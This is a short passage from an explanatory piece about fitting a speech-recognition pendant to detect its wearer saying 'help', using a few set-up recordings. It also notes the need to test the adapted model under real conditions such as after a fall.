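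Recording 140 labelled clips would be tedious for most users, but the pendant needs to recognise only one word. Its wearer could say "help" a few times when a relative or carer sets it up. The company would still need to test the adapted model at home, since a calm recording from set-up may sound quite different from a call for help after a fall.
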